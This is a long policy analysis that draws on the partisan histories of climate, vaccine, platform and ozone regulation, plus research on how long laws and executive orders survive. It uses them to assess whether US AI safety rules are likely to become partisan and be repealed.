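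In 2001, majorities of both parties blamed rising temperatures mainly on pollution from human activities. By March 2026, nearly all Democrats but fewer than a third of Republicans did, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*. The last row of the table comes from a Pew survey of 3,524 adults that month, reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). Pew has asked about federal action on climate change for ten years, and the gap between the parties has never been below 51 points.

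| View | Period | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human activity is the main cause of warming | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Worry a great deal about climate change | 2009–2016 average | 49% | 15% | 34 |
| | Average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 |
| Federal government should do more | 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 |

Most explanations of this gap focus on Republican doubt, but Democrats' views also changed. The gap over the cause of warming grew by 42 points, with 24 coming from Republicans and 18 from Democrats. The gap in worry about warming grew by 24 points, 20 of which came from Democrats.

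Democratic and Republican voters were already moving apart on climate before Gallup's series on causes began. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) studied the public debate in the fall of 1997, when the Clinton administration was campaigning for what became the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans diverged. That July, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy. Senators with different aims voted together, as they did in the 99–1 vote on the AI moratorium, but the parties still split over climate.

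Republican voters may have grown skeptical of climate change mainly in reaction to Democratic politicians. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate skepticism that runs quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986. They used software to measure party cues and other possible influences in news coverage, and found that skepticism moved with politicians' cues, especially those from Democrats. They conclude that many Republicans came to doubt climate science when they heard Democratic leaders speak up for it. An experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans gave them further evidence that the cues helped cause the skepticism.

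Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. This suggests that conservatives learned their climate skepticism, but not their views on evolution, from politics.

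Other researchers put more weight on fossil fuel money. Farrell (2016), in *Corporate Funding and Ideological Polarization about Climate Change*, analyzed 40,785 texts from 1993 to 2013 by 164 organizations skeptical of climate action. Organizations with corporate funding were more likely to have written and spread polarizing material, and the funding was linked to the themes they chose. Oreskes and Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes how a small group of scientists, some with ties to industry, spread doubt about the evidence on tobacco and later on climate change.

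Donors' money may have helped shape the party cues. Starting in 2008, Americans for Prosperity, a group that the industrialists Charles and David Koch helped found and fund, asked candidates to pledge to oppose any climate law that raised government revenue. Well over a hundred members of Congress signed. Few voters read think tank reports, but they could hear a senator repeat the arguments. Merkley and Stecula's data can't show how much of what politicians did began with donors, and the texts Farrell studied can't show how many voters they reached.

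Business leaders were also on both sides of the climate debate, but corporate support for regulation didn't stop the party split once politicians were driving it. In 2007 the heads of General Electric, DuPont, Duke Energy and several other large companies joined environmental groups to ask Congress for a cap on emissions. John McCain, the Republican presidential nominee, promised one in 2008. When the House passed a bill with a cap in 2009, only eight Republicans voted for it, and it died in the Senate.

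Federal climate rules have since changed with almost every change of president. The United States has joined and left the Paris climate agreement twice in under ten years. Barack Obama's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote a plan to cut power plant emissions, but the Supreme Court suspended it before it took effect, and Donald Trump's first administration replaced it with a far weaker one. Democrats used the Congressional Review Act in 2021 to overturn a Trump rule that had loosened limits on methane from oil and gas production, and Republicans used it in 2025 to overturn the federal permission for California's zero-emission car targets.

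Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 without any Republican votes, using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans used the same procedure to repeal much of it in July 2025, although statutes are normally harder to undo than executive actions. The repeal was part of the budget bill from which the Senate had just removed the AI moratorium. The bill ended the tax credit for electric cars that September and set earlier deadlines for wind and solar projects to qualify for credits, but it kept credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and batteries into the 2030s.

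Much of the investment the act encouraged had gone to Republican districts, and 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending its energy credits in March 2025. Nearly all of them then voted for the repeal. The beneficiaries probably helped save some of the credits, but they couldn't get their representatives to vote against the president's main bill.

In February 2026 the EPA also withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the legal basis for its climate rules on cars. Trump's first administration had left that finding in place. During these repeals, 44 percent of Americans worried a great deal about climate change, close to the highest share Gallup has recorded since 1989. Only 6 percent of Republicans did, the lowest share ever, so the lawmakers and officials who carried out the repeals had little to fear from their own voters.

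### Hepatitis B and HPV

Vaccines offer a closer comparison with AI because the maker of one vaccine led the campaign to require it. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) compares the vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. States across the country added hepatitis B shots to their school requirements without controversy, and in 2007 and 2008 more than 90 percent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received them. In those same years, dozens of states considered requiring the HPV vaccine, and legislators in all but one rejected the requirement.

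Kahan and Landrum attribute much of the difference to how the HPV vaccine reached the public. States usually add a vaccine through public health boards, using power delegated by the legislature. Few people notice, and interest groups have little to gain from a fight. States added the hepatitis B vaccine this way. Groups on the religious right had publicly promised not to oppose approval of the HPV vaccine as long as the law did not make it compulsory.

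Several of Merck's decisions about its HPV vaccine, Gardasil, led away from that path. The company asked regulators for fast-track approval, which at first limited the vaccine to girls and women because the danger of cervical cancer justified the faster review. Newspapers and magazines soon argued over whether a shot for 11-year-old girls would encourage promiscuity. Merck then paid for a lobbying campaign by Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck's own staff drafted bills and gave legislators much of the scientific information they relied on.

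Merck also gave money to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who was popular with religious conservatives. On February 2, 2007, Perry ordered that girls be vaccinated before entering sixth grade. Reporters found the donations, and then Merck's payments to Women in Government. Merck suspended its campaign on February 20 (Sonfield 2007, *Merck Backs Off Campaign to Make Cervical Cancer Vaccination School Entry Requirement*). The Republican-controlled Texas legislature overturned the order before anyone was vaccinated under it. Kahan and Landrum call the donations to Perry large, but by early 2007 Merck's political committee had given him only about $21,000 in all, and it was the publicity that hurt the rule.

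Merck had a commercial reason to hurry, since a rival vaccine from GlaxoSmithKline was coming. Kahan and Landrum argue that if Merck had waited for ordinary approval, regulators would probably have cleared the vaccine for both sexes within three years, and most parents would have first heard of it from their children's doctor. They support this with experiments in which people with opposing cultural values moved further apart on the vaccine's risks after reading the same balanced information. Kahan adds in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that the split grew when people saw signs that groups were in conflict over the vaccine.

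This explanation probably gives Merck's tactics too much weight. The critics in 2007 included mainstream public health organizations, which supported vaccination but thought the push for a mandate was unusually fast. Sonfield reports that the three shots cost $360, which was very expensive for a vaccine, and that adolescents had no established system of regular health visits. *Barriers and facilitators to HPV vaccination of young women in high-income countries*, a review of interview studies, reports that some policymakers saw no case for requiring the vaccine for school, since the virus doesn't spread in classrooms. *How Did We Get Here*, a history of vaccine hesitancy, describes objections to an HPV mandate from before the vaccine was approved, along with wide distrust of drug companies.

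By the time most states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school, doctors also had more experience with it than they had with the HPV vaccine in 2007. Kahan and Landrum date the hepatitis B vaccine's approval to the late 1990s, but US regulators approved the first version in 1981. Two vaccines are a very small sample, and there is no way to test what would have happened in 2007 if Merck had promoted its vaccine less.

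A company's involvement did not always defeat a mandate. Virginia passed its HPV vaccine requirement after Merck agreed to open a Gardasil factory in the state. *Perceptions of a State-Level HPV Vaccine Mandate and Exemption Option*, a study of rural Virginians, lists the state among the few places with such a requirement. The law lets parents opt out easily, which gives opponents less reason to fight it.

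### COVID-19 and the return of the school mandates

In October 2021, 91 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans had received a COVID-19 vaccine. It is less clear which party first made the vaccines a partisan issue. Trump's administration had paid for much of their development, and in September 2020 Kamala Harris said she would not take Trump's word alone that a vaccine was safe. After Joe Biden took office, the parties' positions settled. Republican politicians often played down the disease and spread false claims about the vaccines, according to *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

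People associated business leaders with this split, though no company head caused it. Trump accused Pfizer of holding back its trial results until after the 2020 election. According to a conspiracy theory, Bill Gates, the Microsoft founder who has spent billions of dollars on vaccination, wanted to use vaccines to implant microchips in people. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll in May 2020, 44 percent of Republicans and 19 percent of Democrats believed this. Gates became a partisan figure even though he had given no large sums to either party's campaigns at that time.

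*Elite Party Cues Increase Vaccination Intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Trump could undo some of the damage by endorsing the vaccines. In an experiment in March 2021, 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans saw either Trump and other Republicans endorsing the vaccine, Democrats endorsing it, or something unrelated. Intentions to get vaccinated were 7 percent higher in the group that saw Republicans than in the group that saw Democrats, and 5.7 percent higher than in the unrelated group. The Democratic endorsement backfired in some ways, making people less willing to encourage others to get the shot. Merkley and Stecula found a similar reaction on climate change.

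Later tests produced mixed results. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed videos to 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who saw Trump's endorsement were 85 percent more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. But in April 2021, when half of American adults had already received a shot, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* found only weak evidence that a Trump endorsement helped, and it did not clearly beat the alternatives.

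Party leaders can start a partisan split more easily than they can repair it. In October 2021, Larsen and colleagues spent nearly $100,000 showing a 27-second video of Trump's pro-vaccine comments on YouTube in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from places with low vaccination rates. They measured vaccinations rather than intentions, and estimated that the campaign added 103 in the average county, or about one for every dollar spent. The estimate falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and it is weaker when larger counties are given more weight. If the estimate is right, the campaign would have vaccinated about 104,000 people in a country with tens of millions of unvaccinated adults. Crowds also booed Trump that year when he recommended the vaccine.

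Most COVID-19 mandates were gone before Democrats lost power. The Supreme Court blocked Biden's rule for large employers in January 2022. That December, a Democratic-controlled Congress passed a bill ending the military's mandate, and Biden signed it.

The fight over one new vaccine did longer-lasting damage to older vaccine rules, which both parties had accepted for decades. Pew found that Republican support for requiring measles shots for public school students fell from 79 percent in 2019 to 57 percent in 2023, while Democratic support stayed at about 85 percent. State legislators introduced at least 350 anti-vaccine bills in 2025, according to an Associated Press count in Michigan Public's *So far, Florida has failed to end vaccine mandates* (2026).

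Florida has gone furthest toward ending vaccine mandates. In September 2025 its surgeon general, Joseph Ladapo, promised to end "every last one of them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Takes Steps to End All Vaccine Mandates in the State* (2025). Only the legislature can drop the mandates for vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, polio, and measles, mumps and rubella, because they are written into state law. In April 2026 the Republican speaker of the state House, Daniel Perez, refused to bring the matter to a vote. He said he was concerned about children going without vaccines "that have been working for decades," according to KFF Health News' *Efforts To End School Vaccine Mandates Hit a Wall in Florida*.

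The state's health department had required four other vaccines through its own rules, which it can remove without the legislature. It proposed doing so that August (Florida Department of Health, *Immunization Requirements*). The four include the hepatitis B vaccine (FOX 35 Orlando, *Florida proposes dropping 4 vaccines from school entry requirements*). The department paused the plan in October after opponents filed a legal petition (Pedersen, 2026, *State hits pause on plans to remove school vaccine mandates*).

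This is a serious problem for Kahan and Landrum's advice. The quiet administrative path spared the hepatitis B vaccine a fight in the 1990s, but the legislature never voted on the requirement, and a hostile agency could later try to remove it in the same way. The measles requirement had survived so far because it was in a statute and one Republican leader refused to change it. People who want AI safety rules to pass through "Secret Congress" at least aim for statutes, which are less exposed to removal than rules an agency writes quietly.

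Elsewhere the mandates have mostly held. All 50 states still required some vaccines for school in August 2026, though recent changes had generally made it easier to refuse them for non-medical reasons (KFF, *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements*, 2026). A growing number of states had also stopped tying their rules to federal advice, which the Trump administration had changed. A court upheld Connecticut's ban on religious exemptions in September (Golvala, *CT court upholds law*, 2026), and the Supreme Court turned down a Maine father's request for an exemption on December 3 (Totenberg and Hopz, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*, 2026).

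Only five states generally rule out religious exemptions from school vaccine mandates, and one of them, West Virginia, is heavily Republican (Robinson, 2026, *The States Where Parents Can't Claim Religious Vaccine Exemptions*). School vaccine policy therefore still doesn't divide completely along party lines. But a mandate can weaken without being repealed. In Florida, the share of kindergartners with all their shots fell from 93.3 percent in 2020 to 88.9 percent in the 2025–2026 school year, even though every mandate was still in force (WFSU, 2026).

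### Online platforms

Both parties once liked technology companies. In 2015, 71 percent of Americans told Pew that these companies had a positive effect on the country, but by 2019 only 50 percent did. Opinion worsened in both parties, for different reasons. After the 2016 election, many Democrats blamed Facebook for spreading Russian propaganda and false news, while Republicans accused the platforms of suppressing conservatives.

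In January 2021, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Trump after his supporters attacked the Capitol. Pew's surveys show that the parties had moved far apart on what platforms and governments should do about speech, and that users quickly changed their minds about Twitter (now X) after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022.

| View | Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
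| Government should restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information | 2018 | 40% | 37% | 3 |
| | 2021 | 65% | 28% | 37 |
| | 2023 | 70% | 39% | 31 |
| Twitter (later X) is mostly good for American democracy, among its users | 2021 | 47% | 17% | 30 |
| | 2024 | 26% | 53% | −27 |

The gap on false information opened between 2018 and mid-2021. The pandemic and Trump's false claims about the 2020 election also fall in that period, so the bans can't explain the whole gap. The reversal on Twitter is much easier to attribute to Musk, who restored Trump's account, cut back moderation and published internal documents that he said proved bias against conservatives. Within two years of his purchase, the platform's Republican and Democratic users had swapped positions. Some Democrats left, so the 2024 respondents were not all the same people as in 2021.

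Musk didn't change which party wanted government to restrict false information. The gap between the parties was already wide when he bought Twitter and was slightly narrower a year later. This resembles what happened at Tesla, where customers turned against the brand but kept buying electric cars.

In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking and loosened its rules on posts about subjects such as immigration and gender. Mark Zuckerberg said he would work with Trump against foreign governments that were pressing American companies to censor more. The same month, Meta paid $25 million to settle a lawsuit over Trump's suspension. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of Meta in the Harris poll has since widened.

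The clearest example of lawmakers attacking something because of who paid for it also involves Zuckerberg. After he and his wife gave grants to local election offices in 2020, more than two dozen states, most of them under Republican control, banned or restricted private money for running elections. Legislators called the grants "Zuckerbucks." Some states that had shown little interest in the subject before 2020 acted within a year. A business leader's money helped give a policy a party label here, but lawmakers banned the funding itself, not an unrelated rule he favored.

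Both parties can want more regulation but want it to do opposite things. In 2020, Biden and Trump both called for the repeal of Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. Biden thought it let companies spread falsehoods without consequences, while Trump thought it let them censor conservatives. States then passed laws reflecting each view. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing certain politicians or viewpoints, and California passed one in 2022 requiring platforms to report how they moderated hate speech and disinformation. Companies challenged all three laws in court. The Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back to lower courts in 2024, with reasoning that favored the platforms, and California dropped the disputed parts of its law in a settlement with X.

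A poll that asked only whether the government should regulate platforms more would not have shown this conflict. If 60 percent of each party said yes, the poll would show no partisan gap, even though a company that obeyed one party's rule about false information could break the other's.

The parties have agreed more easily on narrower subjects. In 2025 Congress almost unanimously passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove sexual images posted without the subject's consent, including AI fakes. In 2024 a large bipartisan majority voted to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. Despite this support, Trump declined to enforce the law for a year while he arranged a sale. He had supported a ban in 2020 but changed his mind in March 2024, around the time he met Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor whose firm owned a large stake in TikTok's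 parent company. Trump said they didn't discuss TikTok.

When an executive changes sides, a company can drop voluntary commitments more easily than legal obligations. In May 2023 Musk withdrew Twitter (now X) from the European Union's voluntary code on disinformation, which the company had signed under its earlier management. The company was still bound by the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law, and the European Commission fined it €120 million under that law in December 2025. US officials attacked the decision as an assault on American companies, and the dispute became one between governments as well as parties.

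### The ozone layer and the choice of cases

These histories are a biased sample, because people remember and study the rules that became partisan. Suppose business leaders campaign on 50 of 100 new rules, and ten of those 50 become partisan, as do ten of the other 50. Someone who studied only the 20 partisan rules would find that business leaders had campaigned on half of them, and could tell a convincing story about how each campaign made the rule partisan, even though the campaigns had no effect.

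Ozone protection is a useful check because, like climate change, it involved an invisible gas, a warning from scientists and companies that stood to lose money. Some of the politics was also similar. Ronald Reagan's first EPA chief doubted the threat, and in 1987 his interior secretary reportedly suggested that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. But Reagan supported the Montreal Protocol, and no senator voted against it. After Republicans took over Congress in 1995, Tom DeLay, one of their leaders in the House, tried to reverse the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals but failed.

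DuPont's change of position helped, but a company's support alone can't explain the result, since DuPont also supported a cap on carbon emissions in 2007 and the bill to create one failed. The ozone rule was much cheaper than a carbon cap. A few manufacturers made the chemicals and could sell substitutes, and hardly any voters had to change how they lived. A Republican president also supported the rule, so Republicans never had to see it as the other party's project.

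The same approach worked again long after climate change had become partisan. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced the ozone-destroying chemicals, are powerful greenhouse gases. In December 2020 Trump signed a law to cut their production and use by 85 percent over 15 years. The Democrat Tom Carper and the Republican John Kennedy, who later wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored it in the Senate. American manufacturers wanted the law because they already made the replacements, some of them in Kennedy's state, Louisiana. In 2022 the Senate approved the matching treaty amendment 69–27, with 21 Republicans in favor. So even on a partisan issue, a narrow rule can attract both parties when the companies it covers expect to profit from it.

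Ozone is also a hand-picked case, so it can't show how often rules avoid becoming partisan. But ozone, hydrofluorocarbons and hepatitis B together show that a dangerous product and a company with money at stake are not enough to produce a party split.

### How closely AI fits

Merck is the nearest parallel to a frontier developer that campaigns for safety rules. It knew more about its product than legislators did, gave them the facts and asked them for a law. Anton Leicht warned Anthropic about mixing these roles. But Merck wanted states to require a product it sold, while a testing rule burdens the developer that asks for it. Critics who suspect Anthropic of self-interest therefore have to argue that the rule would hurt its competitors more, which is a less obvious charge than the one Merck faced.

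Merck also tried to appeal to both sides. Kahan and Landrum suggest it may have hoped that Perry would offset the effect of Women in Government on conservatives. Instead, once reporters found its payments to both, each made the other look worse. Leading the Future and Public First, the rival AI election networks, also court both parties, which keeps their money from marking AI rules as one party's cause. But in Texas, a legislature controlled by Perry's own party overturned his order, which suggests that courting both parties may not protect AI rules from a backlash against the industry itself.

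Musk's purchase of Twitter is the best evidence that one business leader can quickly change which party trusts a company, but it is much weaker evidence that a leader can change which rules voters want. Twitter's exit from the EU's voluntary disinformation code under Musk is clearer evidence that AI developers could abandon their own voluntary commitments.

Of these issues, climate change had the largest and most lasting partisan gap, and politicians did more than business leaders to publicly tie it to a party. Fossil fuel companies and their owners still mattered, but mostly by funding arguments and pledges that politicians then took up. If AI follows the same course, the donations of Greg Brockman or Dario Amodei will matter less than Democrats' election-night boasts about regulating AI and Trump's attacks on AI "doomers." An AI executive who finances candidates could still have the kind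 of influence fossil fuel companies had, even if voters never learn the executive's name.

AI safety rules have some advantages over climate rules. The duties fall on a handful of companies, as the ozone rules did, and most voters would notice no change in their lives. The partisan gap on specific AI safety rules is also still 12 points or less in most polls, smaller than the 20-point gap on the cause of global warming in 2001. But no developer has a safer substitute to sell in place of a powerful model, so the industry has less to gain from regulation than DuPont or the makers of new refrigerants had.

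The platform history is most relevant to rules about what AI models may say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were free of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion, while Colorado's 2024 law had tried to stop AI from discriminating against protected groups. The order and the law both aim at bias, but the parties disagree about what counts as bias. They aren't yet divided like this over testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so adding bias tests to a bill that requires weapons tests could lose it Republican votes.

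## Does a party label shorten the life of a rule?

Studies that follow every program, major repeal or executive order over several decades avoid the bias of picking famous cases such as climate and vaccines. They mostly find that existing policies are at more risk when the party in power changes, though how much more depends heavily on the kind of policy. They are better evidence about elections than about party labels, because they measure who controlled the government, not whether voters associated a policy with one party or which executives had funded the campaigns of the policy's sponsors.

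### Programs and laws

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They found that Congress often cut, restructured or ended programs, and did so more often after control had switched from one party to the other.

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited this research and put the risk of a program ending or changing form at 4 to 5 percent a year during its first decade. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programs would end or change form within ten years. But programs spend public money, which gives Congress a reason to look at them every year. A rule that makes companies test their models costs the government little and comes up for review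 less often.

Outright repeal of a major law is much rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched newspapers and reference works and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. They estimated how long laws last before repeal using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment.

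Congress was most likely to repeal a law when the majority party was ideologically united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) gives the example of January 1995, when Republicans took both chambers after 40 years in the House minority. Its model predicts that a fairly large increase in their unity (one standard deviation) roughly tripled the probability of repeal (a 208 percent increase). Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

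Control of Congress now changes too often for either party to build up 40 years of grievances, which should make repeals less common. Major repeals also don't always reverse the other party's work. President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, signed the best-known repeal after 1995, which ended limits on combining commercial and investment banking.

Research on amendments gives reason to doubt that bipartisan laws are safer. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that significant laws written by diverse coalitions kept their original terms for less time than those written by strong, unified ones. A later report on their project adds that Congress was quicker to amend laws passed under divided government, when one party holds the presidency and the other holds at least one chamber of Congress. A united majority can write the law it wants and protect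 it against later changes, while a compromise may contain parts that each side hopes to revise.

That result supports people who want one party to pass strong AI rules while it can. But an amendment can strengthen a law, so a law that Congress amends early hasn't necessarily failed. Maltzman and Shipan also argue that divisive laws give future majorities more chances to reopen them, so a party that passes a law over unanimous opposition benefits from unity but also takes on that risk.

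*How long do policy changes matter?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes a study of close referendums in US states. A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in place, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had narrowly failed. Both groups started with about the same public support, so most of the 40-point difference comes from having become law. State referendums aren't federal statutes, but the result suggests that a bare majority can change policy for a very long time.

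A nonpartisan start doesn't guarantee that a rule will last. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) compare the three biggest campaigns since 1900 to repeal domestic measures that Congress had approved. Only the campaign against Prohibition, the constitutional ban on alcohol, succeeded. Party seems to have played no role when Congress first took up the ban, yet the country repealed it in 1933, 14 years after ratification. Republicans led the passage of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which restricted labor unions, though most House Democrats also voted for it. Democratic platforms called for repealing all or part of the act nine times between 1948 and 1980, and it is still law. The campaign against the Affordable Care Act, which Democrats passed alone, failed in 2017. These cases show that opponents need more than a partisan grievance to repeal a law, but they don't show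 that a party label protects one, because Mayhew and Yan chose extreme cases.

### Executive orders

A president acting alone can revoke an executive order, so a change of party should matter more for these orders. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, applied survival analysis to orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that presidents were more likely to revoke orders from predecessors they disagreed with. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected errors in these data and extended them to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders.

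On average, an order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. If that were the case for half of all orders, the risk would be about 9 percent under a president of the same party and 13 percent under one from the other party. That increase is large in relative terms, but most orders survive a president from the other party too. Excluding ceremonial orders, about 74 percent of those in the study have never been revoked.

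Many revocations also have nothing to do with party conflict. Presidents from the issuing president's own party made more than half of all revocations, and in 29 percent of cases presidents revoked their own orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan used a single order to cancel more than 360 others, most of them long obsolete. That order accounts for about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's original data, and the main results weaken without it. When Lowande and Poznansky reran her models with different control variables, several effects shrank or changed direction, and the effect of disagreement between the issuing president and the later one was the most robust.

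Averages also hide orders that are reversed whenever the White House changes party. Reagan barred US foreign aid to organizations abroad that provided abortions. Clinton reversed the policy in 1993, and every change of party since then has flipped it again, most recently in 2025, when Trump restored it. This policy has about as strong a party label as any, and its record is far worse than the 13 percent risk for an ordinary order would suggest. That average would also understate the risk to an AI order with a similar label.

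An order's content also affects whether it lasts. Presidents revoked 21 percent of orders that moved, released or reassigned government property or staff, and 30 percent of the rest. A successor can't easily take back land that the government has sold or make released documents secret again. Orders of this kind were a majority until the early 1950s but have made up only about one in five since the Reagan years. A duty to report test results is easy to cancel because it depends on continued enforcement. Results already published stay public, and a testing laboratory with staff and equipment takes more effort to close.

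Congress and public opinion may also keep a new president from revoking orders. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013, estimates that the odds of revocation in a given year were 86 percent lower under divided government than under unified government, and 83 percent lower when 46 percent of the public disapproved of the president than when 28 percent did. These estimates may be fragile, since divided government was one of the variables whose effect changed with the choice of controls in Lowande and Poznansky's tests.

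All these data end before Trump's return to office. In January 2025, Trump rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and other directives in a single document, including the order on AI. By comparison, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 figure includes memoranda. Still, a model based on earlier decades probably understates the current risk of revocation.

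### How polarization both threatens and protects rules

As the parties polarize, each dislikes more of what the other has done, so a new majority has more reason to undo it. Each party also becomes more united, which is one of the conditions under which Ragusa and Birkhead found more repeals.

Polarization also makes repeal harder, because most bills need opposition votes in the Senate, and fewer of those votes are available as the parties move apart. In *Interpreting an Unamendable Text*, Merrill (2018) argues that polarization has made basic statutes such as the Sherman Antitrust Act even harder to amend. Ragusa and Birkhead also found fewer repeals when the House and Senate were further apart.

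A party also seldom controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress at once. Farhang (2021) calculates that government was divided 69 percent of the time from Richard Nixon's presidency through Trump's first term. Unified control makes it easier to pass laws, and Ansolabehere and Palmer link it to four more significant acts per Congress in the twentieth century. But a new majority has limited time, and an AI testing law would compete for it with taxes, immigration and health care.

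Polarization can make a safety statute more likely to survive and an executive order less likely to. Suppose, using invented figures, that it doubles the chance that a new government wants to end a safety rule, from 30 to 60 percent, but cuts the chance that such a government can pass a repeal from 30 to 10 percent. A statute's chance of repeal then falls from 9 to 6 percent. A president can revoke an executive order without anyone's consent, so its chance of revocation rises from 30 to 60 percent.

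The protection for statutes depends on Senate rules. A simple majority of senators could end the 60-vote requirement, and budget reconciliation already avoids it. But reconciliation is meant for provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, so it is better suited to repealing tax credits than to repealing a duty to test models. Lawmakers can try to get around this by tying a provision to federal funding, as Senate Republicans did in 2025 when they linked the proposed moratorium on state AI laws to broadband grants. A statute that is hard to amend can also go out of date. If a law covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, for example, Congress may be unable to adjust the threshold as the technology changes.

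Recent agency rules have much less protection because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel them by simple majority. Republicans have used the act more each time they have regained the White House since 2001, which fits a growing wish to undo opponents' work when doing so doesn't require 60 votes.

Republican majorities have canceled 40 of the 43 rules struck down so far under the Congressional Review Act. The act is more useful to a party that wants fewer rules, since Congress can use it to remove a rule but not to write one. If Republicans become the party opposed to AI safety rules, a rule that a Democratic administration finishes in its last months will be much more likely to be canceled than a deregulatory rule that a Republican administration finishes late.

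### Who will defend the rule?

Patashnik argues that a reform's survival depends mainly on what happens after it passes. In his account, a reform lasts if it creates groups that benefit from it and gives companies reasons to invest on the assumption that it will stay. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) describe how Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, won steady support in Congress and how the people it covered came to see it as a right. They call this policy feedback. Lawmakers can pursue it deliberately, and Levinson and Sachs point out that strengthening a policy's supporters can protect it as effectively as a formal barrier to repeal.

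Patashnik contrasts two reforms that passed with votes from both parties. After Congress deregulated air fares and routes in 1978, new airlines entered the market, established ones rebuilt their networks, and the fare-setting agency closed. Few companies wanted the old rules back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and ended many special tax breaks, but the groups that lost them stayed organized and kept lobbying. Congress soon raised rates again and added new breaks. Bipartisan support at the start can't explain why airline deregulation lasted while the tax reform eroded.

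A party label could also weaken a rule before anyone votes on repeal, by leading companies to expect that the rule won't last. According to the report on Maltzman and Shipan's project, companies won't invest in complying with a law if they expect Congress to repeal or revise it. If AI developers believe that a testing law will disappear after the next election, they will hire fewer testers and build less of their work around it. They will then have less to lose from repeal and less reason to oppose it.

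The Affordable Care Act of 2010 is the best test of Patashnik's account on a law with a strong party label. *Congress in Reverse*, Ragusa and Birkhead's book on repeals, describes how Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes to repeal it. After winning the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2016, they tried to repeal it through reconciliation. By then, both hospitals and the people the law insured stood to lose from repeal. The last attempt failed 51 to 49, with three Republicans voting no.

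Survival by one vote is weak evidence for a theory. The Affordable Care Act also survived the Supreme Court by one vote in 2012, and Scheffler (2024) stresses that it nearly fell several times and lost significant sections. He attributes the losses partly to trade-offs its supporters made between passing the law and making it last.

The pattern of survival and repeal fits Patashnik's account fairly well. The subsidies, the expansion of Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and the protections for sick people all remained, although Republicans added work requirements to the Medicaid expansion in 2025. The parts that imposed costs on people or companies did worse. In 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Two years later, a Democratic House and a Republican Senate agreed to repeal taxes on insurers, medical devices and expensive employer plans.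 The taxed companies had lobbied hard for repeal, and few voters would have noticed the benefit of keeping the taxes.

An AI testing rule is more like the medical device tax than like health insurance. It would cost a few rich companies money and slightly reduce risk for everyone. Its most likely defenders are companies that sell testing services, and developers that have already paid for tests and want their rivals to do the same. By this reasoning, the rule would be vulnerable even if no executive had ever donated to a party.

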